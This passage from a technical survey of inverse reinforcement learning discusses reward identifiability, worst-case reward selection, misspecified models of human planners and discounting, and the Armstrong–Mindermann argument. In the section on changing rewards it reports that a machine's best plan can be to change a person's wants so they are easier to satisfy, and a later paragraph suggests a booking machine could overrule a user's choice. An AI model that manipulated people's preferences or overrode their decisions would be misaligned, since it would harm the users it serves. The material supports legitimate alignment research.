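An engineer who can accept a loss of 1 can let the robot cross. Otherwise, it is enough to ask the person whether the robot should cross the second room or wait, provided they answer without error. If they say "wait", only −1 remains. If they say "cross", −0.5 and 0 remain, and crossing is best under both. Either way, the loss from planning falls to zero. But after "cross", an estimate of how *much* better crossing is could still be wrong by 0.75, so the observer would need more feedback to estimate that accurately.

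Stronger assumptions about the person, such as treating a demonstrator as perfect instead of nearly perfect, can also lower the uninformativeness. Lazzati and Metelli warn that this reduces only the error the observer can measure, and that a false assumption could add a larger error the observer can't measure.

Their measure is more forgiving than Skalse and colleagues' criterion, which requires every reward in the set to lead to the same output. Suppose one candidate gives 1 for a first action and 0 for a second, while another gives 1 − Δ for the first and 1 for the second. The best action differs, so the criterion fails even if Δ is 0.01. Yet always taking the first action never loses more than 0.01. (Lazzati and Metelli's aside that an even mix of the two actions is better still is wrong for small Δ, since an even mix loses 0.5 under the first candidate.)

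### Why the safest reward may be one the person can't have

Sometimes the output has to be a reward because another system will do the planning. The reward with the best worst-case outcome can then lie outside the feasible set. In an example adapted from Lazzati and Metelli, a robot can serve tea, coffee or water. The person values either tea at 1 and coffee at 0, or coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and values water at 0.5 in both cases.

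A robot that optimises either candidate serves the drink that candidate ranks first, and loses 1 if the other candidate is true. A robot whose reward ranks water first never loses more than 0.5, but that reward is not in the feasible set because neither candidate ranks water first. Adding every weighted average of the two candidates to the set doesn't change this, because under any average either tea or coffee is worth at least 0.5, the value of water.

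The same can happen when the aim is to estimate the reward itself. For example, a set might contain the rewards (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) over three state–action pairs, together with all their weighted averages. The reward (0, 0, 0) is the only one that differs from all of these by at most 1 in every entry. It isn't in the set, because its entries add up to 0 and those of every reward in the set add up to at least 1.

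A reward chosen this way suits the task it was chosen for. But it contradicts the evidence about what the person wants, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a description of their preferences or reuse it for a different task.

Choosing the reward with the smallest worst-case loss can improve on an arbitrary pick from the feasible set, but how much depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like a distance, this choice can at most halve the largest possible error. If the loss measures how well a planner does with the chosen reward, the improvement has no such limit. The feasible set for a perfect expert includes the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, so a planner given that reward may choose the worst policy available. In the same environment, a planner loses nothing if it is given a reward under which only the demonstrated policy is optimal.

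### An algorithm for comparing two policies

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more reward one policy earns than another, but they don't have an efficient method for every use of the reward function. Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations that fall short of the optimum by at most a declared amount, as well as comparisons between trajectories or between policies, such as which of two drivers drives better. The feedback can come from different environments.

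Each piece of feedback gives a convex constraint on the reward, so a computer can efficiently find the smallest difference m and the largest difference M that the feasible set allows. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint (m + M)/2 as its estimate and (M − m)/2 as the uninformativeness. In the second room, m = −1 and M = 2, so the estimate is 0.5 and the uninformativeness is 1.5, as shown in the table.

When the algorithm has to estimate the policies and dynamics from samples, Theorem 5.3 guarantees with high probability that the error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and that the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the correct value. For n states, k actions and H steps, the number of trajectories needed from each policy grows as

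nkH⁵ / (ε²ξ²).

The margin ξ comes from assuming that at least one reward satisfies every constraint with ξ to spare. This excludes demonstrators who are declared perfect, since no reward can make a policy better than optimal. The bound is also large. With 12 states, three actions, five steps and ε = ξ = 0.1, it is about a billion trajectories, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The researchers illustrate the algorithm on a road of that size, with three lanes and three kinds of object. A simulated person, Alice, values the objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true value is 0.39. Six pieces of simulated feedback, all consistent with her reward, left possible values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. The actual error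 was 0.19. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used exact policies and dynamics, so it didn't test how well the algorithm works with limited samples.

### Worst case or average

An observer with a posterior distribution over rewards could instead minimise the *expected* loss. If the three rug weights are equally likely, crossing the second room has an expected loss of 0.33 and waiting 0.83, so crossing is the better choice under both methods. But suppose the evidence puts 90% probability on −1 and 5% on each of the others. Waiting then has the lower expected loss, at 0.125 compared with 0.9 for crossing. Crossing is still the choice under the worst-case rule, which does not depend on how likely each candidate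 is.

The rule is also sensitive to extreme candidates. If the observer adds a candidate with a rug weight of −5, crossing could lose 13, and the rule switches to waiting. If that candidate had a probability of 0.1%, it would add only about 0.013 to the expected loss from crossing.

Noisy feedback makes some rewards very improbable but excludes none, so the observer also has to decide which rewards are too improbable to count. The worst case depends on that cutoff.

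Averaging can hide ambiguity that the data can't resolve. If two rewards predict the same data, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected. An observer who has seen a million demonstrations in one environment may therefore report a small expected loss in another environment that depends entirely on the prior. The worst-case loss would show that the demonstrations had not ruled out a large loss there.

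Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst-case rule because their setting provides no distribution over rewards. They mention that Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) replace the average with risk measures, which can give more weight to bad outcomes. If the prior is credible and mistakes are easy to undo, averaging makes better use of the evidence. The worst-case loss is still worth calculating, because a large gap between it and the average loss means that the decision depends on the prior or on a few unlikely rewards.

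### Picking one reward from imperfect demonstrations

Kim and colleagues select a reward from the feasible set of several imperfect demonstrators by comparing them with a baseline policy known to be much worse. They choose the feasible reward that maximises

average return of the demonstrators − return of the baseline.

A constant reward gives a difference of zero, so the rule does not select it when another feasible reward separates the two. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning.

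For any reward in the feasible set, they also bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best policy under that reward. One of their bounds doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as, for each badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared limit rules it out.

In a test on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 under the selected reward, and with 20 it fell short by 0.043. Under a reward fitted by maximum entropy, which treats the pooled demonstrations as soft-optimal, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it, so a low score doesn't show that a reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

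Their second experiment tests this more directly. Each of five demonstrators used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and called the others incorrectly. The researchers trained a small language model to score answers, then measured how often it scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would get 50%. Their method reached 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%.

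The reward that best separates demonstrators from a baseline may not be the safest one in a new environment. In the original room with the rug, suppose the baseline picks one of the four paths at random. The long way then beats it by 2.25 if the rug weight is −1, by 1.875 if it is −0.5 and by 1.5 if it is 0. The rule selects −1 because it gives the largest margin of these three candidates. A robot with that reward would wait in the second room, and waiting has the larger worst-case loss of the two policies.

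In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares criterion to pick one reward, by convention, from all those that make an expert's policy soft-optimal. They then bound how far an estimate from limited data can be from that reward. They state that this selects a representative of the set and doesn't remove the ambiguity. The expert's actual reward may therefore be much further from the estimate than the bound.

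## When the model of the human is itself uncertain

Choosing for the worst case protects only against rewards left in the feasible set, and the true reward may not be one of them if the observer has the wrong model of the person. The results on several environments assume that the person has the same reward in all of them, understands the dynamics and discounts the future at a known rate. They also assume that the observer knows the person's planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the observer can't always tell from the data.

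### Rewards that change with the setting

The rank test combines two observations by equating two formulas for the same reward. If the person's reward changes between the observations, the equations may or may not conflict.

Suppose the observer of the two-state example watches the agent at γ = 0.5 and then at γ = 0, and between the two observations the reward for staying in A falls from 1 to 0.9 while the reward for staying in B rises from 0 to 0.1. At γ = 0, the log-odds of staying are then 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. Both states imply that 0.5(v₁(A) − v₁(B)) = 0.448, so the redundant equation is consistent with the others, and the observer calculates a reward that is wrong for both settings. With n states and two environments that pass the rank test, the second reward can differ from the first in 2n − 1 independent ways without causing a conflict, and only one of these is the harmless constant.

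More environments provide more checks on the assumptions, but a conflict shows only that some assumption is false. The observer could ask the person to compare the same outcome in two environments, or could allow the reward to depend on the environment. But if the rewards in different environments are unrelated, observations from one don't help to interpret those from another, and each reward remains as uncertain as if the observer had seen only that environment.

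A person's behaviour may also change while their reward function stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, discuss a person who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have made the person want the product, or it may have overridden what they want. Both explanations predict the same purchases with and without the advertisement. The difference matters for a machine that tries to satisfy the person, because under the first explanation it can succeed by giving them wants that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that changing the person's wants can be the machine's best plan even if it assigns the first explanation a low probability.

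Transport researchers face this problem in practice when they use observed trips to forecast the effect of a toll or a road closure. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward that reproduces current trips does not necessarily give a credible forecast. A flexible reward can fit the effects of congestion, recording errors and unavailable routes as if they were travellers' preferences. Tran and colleagues find only limited evidence from actual interventions and from transfer between road networks.

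### False beliefs about the dynamics

For the commuter, the train is worth 1, a clear drive 3 and a jam 0, and the road is clear half the time. If she thinks it is clear only 20% of the time, she values driving at 0.6 and, with β = 1, drives on 40% of days. An observer who knows the values of the train and a jam, and assumes she is right about the traffic, infers that a clear drive is worth 1.2. The observer would then recommend the train over a road that is clear 75% of the time, although driving on that road is worth 2.25 to her.

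Watching her on that second road may reveal the mistake. If she thinks every road is clear 20% of the time, she drives on 40% of days there too, which implies that a clear drive is worth 0.8, not the 1.2 estimated from the first road. But suppose she underestimates the chance of a clear road by the same factor everywhere, so that 50% becomes 20% and 75% becomes 30%. Then her behaviour on every road implies 1.2, and observing more roads cannot distinguish her from someone with accurate beliefs who cares less about a clear drive.

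A comparison can, because the observer can state the outcome. She picks a clear drive over the train 88% of the time, but would pick it only 55% of the time if its value were 1.2. The observer also needs to ask her to choose between the train and a jam, whose values are known, to check that β is the same in her answers as in her daily choices.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student makes only random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

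### An unknown discount factor

Theorem 1 holds for any discount factor γ. An observer can set γ to 0.1 or 0.9 in the formula and, either way, obtain a reward that fits the observed policy exactly. The observer therefore can't infer anything about how patient the person is from a single policy without restricting the reward.

Suppose the observer of the two-state example doesn't know that γ is 0.5 but can make the task end after one step. In that version only the immediate reward counts, so the observer learns that staying is worth 1 more than switching in A, and the same as switching in B. Comparing this with behaviour in the full task gives

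γ(v(A) − v(B)) = 0.348.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a difference in value of 0.697 satisfies this equation. So does an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a difference of 0.387, if both actions in A are worth 0.31 less to it than to the first agent. The second agent is more patient and values A less, but it behaves exactly like the first in both versions of the task.

A third version, in which the task ends after each step with probability one half, can in principle distinguish the two agents. The first agent stays in A 76.2% of the time and the second 76.1%. The observer would need to see roughly 270,000 choices in A for this difference to reach two standard errors.

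Alternatively, the observer can assume that switching in A has the same reward as staying in B, since both lead to B. Theorem 1 then gives v(A) − v(B) ≈ 0.697, and therefore γ = 0.5. But if the agent is really the more patient one, with γ = 0.9, the assumption is false and the observer still infers γ = 0.5.

Economists use assumptions of this kind too. One, which Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar, is that there is an anchor action whose reward the observer knows in every state. For any given discount factor γ, a single policy then determines all the other rewards. If the observer also knows that two of these rewards are equal, this gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown. Multiplying out the fractions turns it into a polynomial equation of degree at most n, the number of states. Unless the equation holds for every γ, only finitely many values of γ satisfy it, but there may be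 more than one.

A person may also have no fixed discount factor. Shah and colleagues describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, once the 30 days have passed, take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Under a constant discount factor γ, the one-day delay has the same effect in both choices, so the preference can't reverse. Comparisons at different delays can detect that the discount factor isn't constant, provided the person's valuation of the money itself stays the same.

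### How much damage a small error can do

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's model of the human is slightly wrong. To measure the distance between two rewards, they first make each as small as possible using potential shaping and shifts of reward between next states. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite.

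A wrong β does not affect this measure, because it changes only the scale of the reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has the discount factor or the dynamics wrong by *any* amount, the distance between the two rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. (They describe this as nearly orthogonal, but a right angle would give 0.71.) The theorem on dynamics covers false beliefs held by the person as well as by the observer.

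The two-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true γ is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.49. When the observer applies Theorem 1 with some choice of v, the resulting reward contains 0.49v(next state) instead of 0.5v(next state). Compared with a reward that fits the behaviour at the true γ, it adds 0.01v(next state). If v(A) is −200 and v(B) is 0, the agent seems to lose 2 each time it arrives in A or stays there. Planning with this reward at γ = 0.5 sends the agent to B, while the true reward keeps it in A. The distance between the two rewards is about 0.86.

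A small change in the dynamics can cause the same trouble when reward is shifted between next states. Adding 100 to the reward for a clear drive and subtracting 100 from the reward for a jam cancels exactly if each happens half the time. If the road is clear 51% of the time, the same shift raises the expected reward for driving by 2.

These worst cases need extreme rewards. The inferred reward in the two-state example ranges from about −202 to 98, although a reward of 1 for staying in A explains the same behaviour. If the observer knows that no two rewards differ by more than 4, then v(A) − v(B) must lie between about −2 and 3.4, and the false bonus is at most 0.034. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards to avoid such cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

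They also prove that for any continuous model, including the soft-optimal one, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. Take a reward under which all policies are equally good, and add either a tiny preference or its opposite. The two resulting policies are almost the same, but the rankings are reversed. An agent with such a tiny preference loses very little when someone gets it backwards, but the distance doesn't reflect this because it scales every reward to the same length.

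In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the planner leave the ranking of policies correct for every possible reward. For the soft-optimal model, only a wrong β does. The person's β may even depend on the reward, so they can be careful about some goals and careless about others. But if their choices follow a different noise model, the ranking will be wrong for some rewards. If the model assumes a perfect expert, any error can make the ranking wrong.

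### The argument that any reward fits

Suppose the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), in which R is the reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation then adds nothing.
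2. Every reward fits π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.
3. The observer therefore needs a reason to prefer some pairs to others. An obvious candidate is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
4. Some of the simplest pairs are useless. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
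5. A pair that people would accept as a sensible account of someone's wants and biases is more complicated than these, so a preference for simplicity favours the useless ones.

Step 2 has a one-line proof but severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever policy a robot follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Step 4 holds because any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, and a short addition to a program for π produces each useless pair. This step depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the true pair either.

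Step 5 is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with evidence about people. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. They also point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

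The argument doesn't need step 5 to show that simplicity fails, because every sensible pair has an equally simple opposite. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. If p maximises reward, then −p minimises it. Changing R to −R changes the sign of every policy's total, so the policy that earns the most under R earns the least under −R. This is true for all dynamics and discount factors. A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R therefore behave identically in every environment.

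The rank test can't determine the sign of β, because in Theorem 1 changing that sign changes the sign of every reward in the feasible set, in all environments at once. An observer of the two-state example who allows a negative β finds a second solution, in which staying in A has a reward of −1 and the agent prefers lower reward. This solution predicts the same probabilities as the true reward at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0. The earlier results avoid it by assuming that β is positive.

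### Whether asking the person helps

Comparisons have the same problem. In the reward-rational model, the probability of an answer depends on β times the reward, and (−β)(−r) = βr, so reversing both signs leaves the probability unchanged. This also applies to corrections, stops and instructions if the observer models them as choices and doesn't know the sign of β.

Even when a person states the reward directly, as in "a step in dirt has a reward of −2", the observer has to assume that the person is reporting their reward and not its opposite. For any rule that turns rewards into sentences, a mirrored rule turns the opposite reward into the same sentences. The person can't remove this doubt by adding "and I mean what I say", because the mirrored rule could produce that sentence too.

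A weak assumption can settle the sign. The commuter chooses the car more often than the train both on her daily trips and in the survey, so the β values for the two kinds of feedback have the same sign. An observer who assumes only that her survey answers favour what she wants can conclude that her daily choices do too.

To separate a person's wants from her biases, Armstrong and Mindermann consider asking people how rational they are, but the answers depend on culture and on the order of the questions. After researchers argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, some people changed their minds about which answer was rational. The observer would need a rule for deciding which of the person's judgements to believe.

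Another option is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who probably has the weaker hand but is playing very confidently. She stays in. Either she wants his money and is going by the cards, or she wants him to win and is going by his confidence. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could tell which is right by examining the program she runs, but only if they already knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

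Even the standard models leave it unclear what counts as a mistake. Kang proves that the soft-optimal model and the economists' model predict exactly the same data. In the economists' model, the person always takes the best option, but an option's value includes a momentary taste that the observer can't see. If the commuter takes the train one morning when driving is better on average, she had a private reason under the economists' model but chose partly at random under the soft-optimal model. A machine that booked her travel could overrule her if she chose partly at random, but shouldn't if she had a private reason.

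### Learning the planner from data

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and so must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues try out some assumptions that might be enough. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't sufficient by itself, because a minimiser of −R can also be consistent, so they also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

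If the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, a neural network can learn the planner from the person's behaviour in those tasks. The observer then holds the planner fixed and searches for the reward that best explains behaviour in each remaining task. This calibrates the whole planner instead of only β. If the observer knows no rewards, the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and the observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

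The researchers tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 gridworlds. One was optimal, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead, or tempted by nearby rewards in two different ways. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of six.

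| How the observer models the planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on noisily rational agents | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network adjusted together with the rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

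Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The gain was largest for the two noisy demonstrators that could be tempted by nearby rewards. One gave in to the temptation, and the other planned a detour to avoid it. With known rewards, the learned planner scored about 98% or 99% for these two, compared with about 75% to 77% for a network that assumed only noise.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using an approximate network is much larger than the benefit of learning. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact algorithm reached 98.1% and the learned planners 86.9% and 88.5%. But exact planning is better only when its model of the person is roughly right. The exact algorithm did very badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, so across all twelve demonstrators in their own results, the benefit of learning outweighed the loss.

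False beliefs about the dynamics did little harm in these tests. An observer who assumed the demonstrator was optimal scored 87.5% when the demonstrator was overconfident, 88.0% when it was underconfident, and 87.3% when it really was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that finding the best square is enough to do well in these gridworlds, and a demonstrator with false beliefs still ends up there. Skalse and Abate's worst cases are therefore possible but not typical, though a task with a single best destination is a mild test.

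The experiment also tested a version that doesn't assume the person is close to optimal. It skipped the initial training on optimal agents and adjusted the planner and rewards together, and it earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet it was the best at predicting the optimal demonstrator's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls, with an accuracy of 72.4% compared with 63.6% for the version with initial training. So accurate predictions in new environments are not evidence that the inferred reward is right.

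All the demonstrators were simulated, and each used a single planner for every task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. If so, a planner learned from tasks with known rewards could be wrong for tasks where the reward has to be inferred.

A person's bias can even help the observer, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would also learn which reward is larger, but would wrongly conclude that it was worth the danger.
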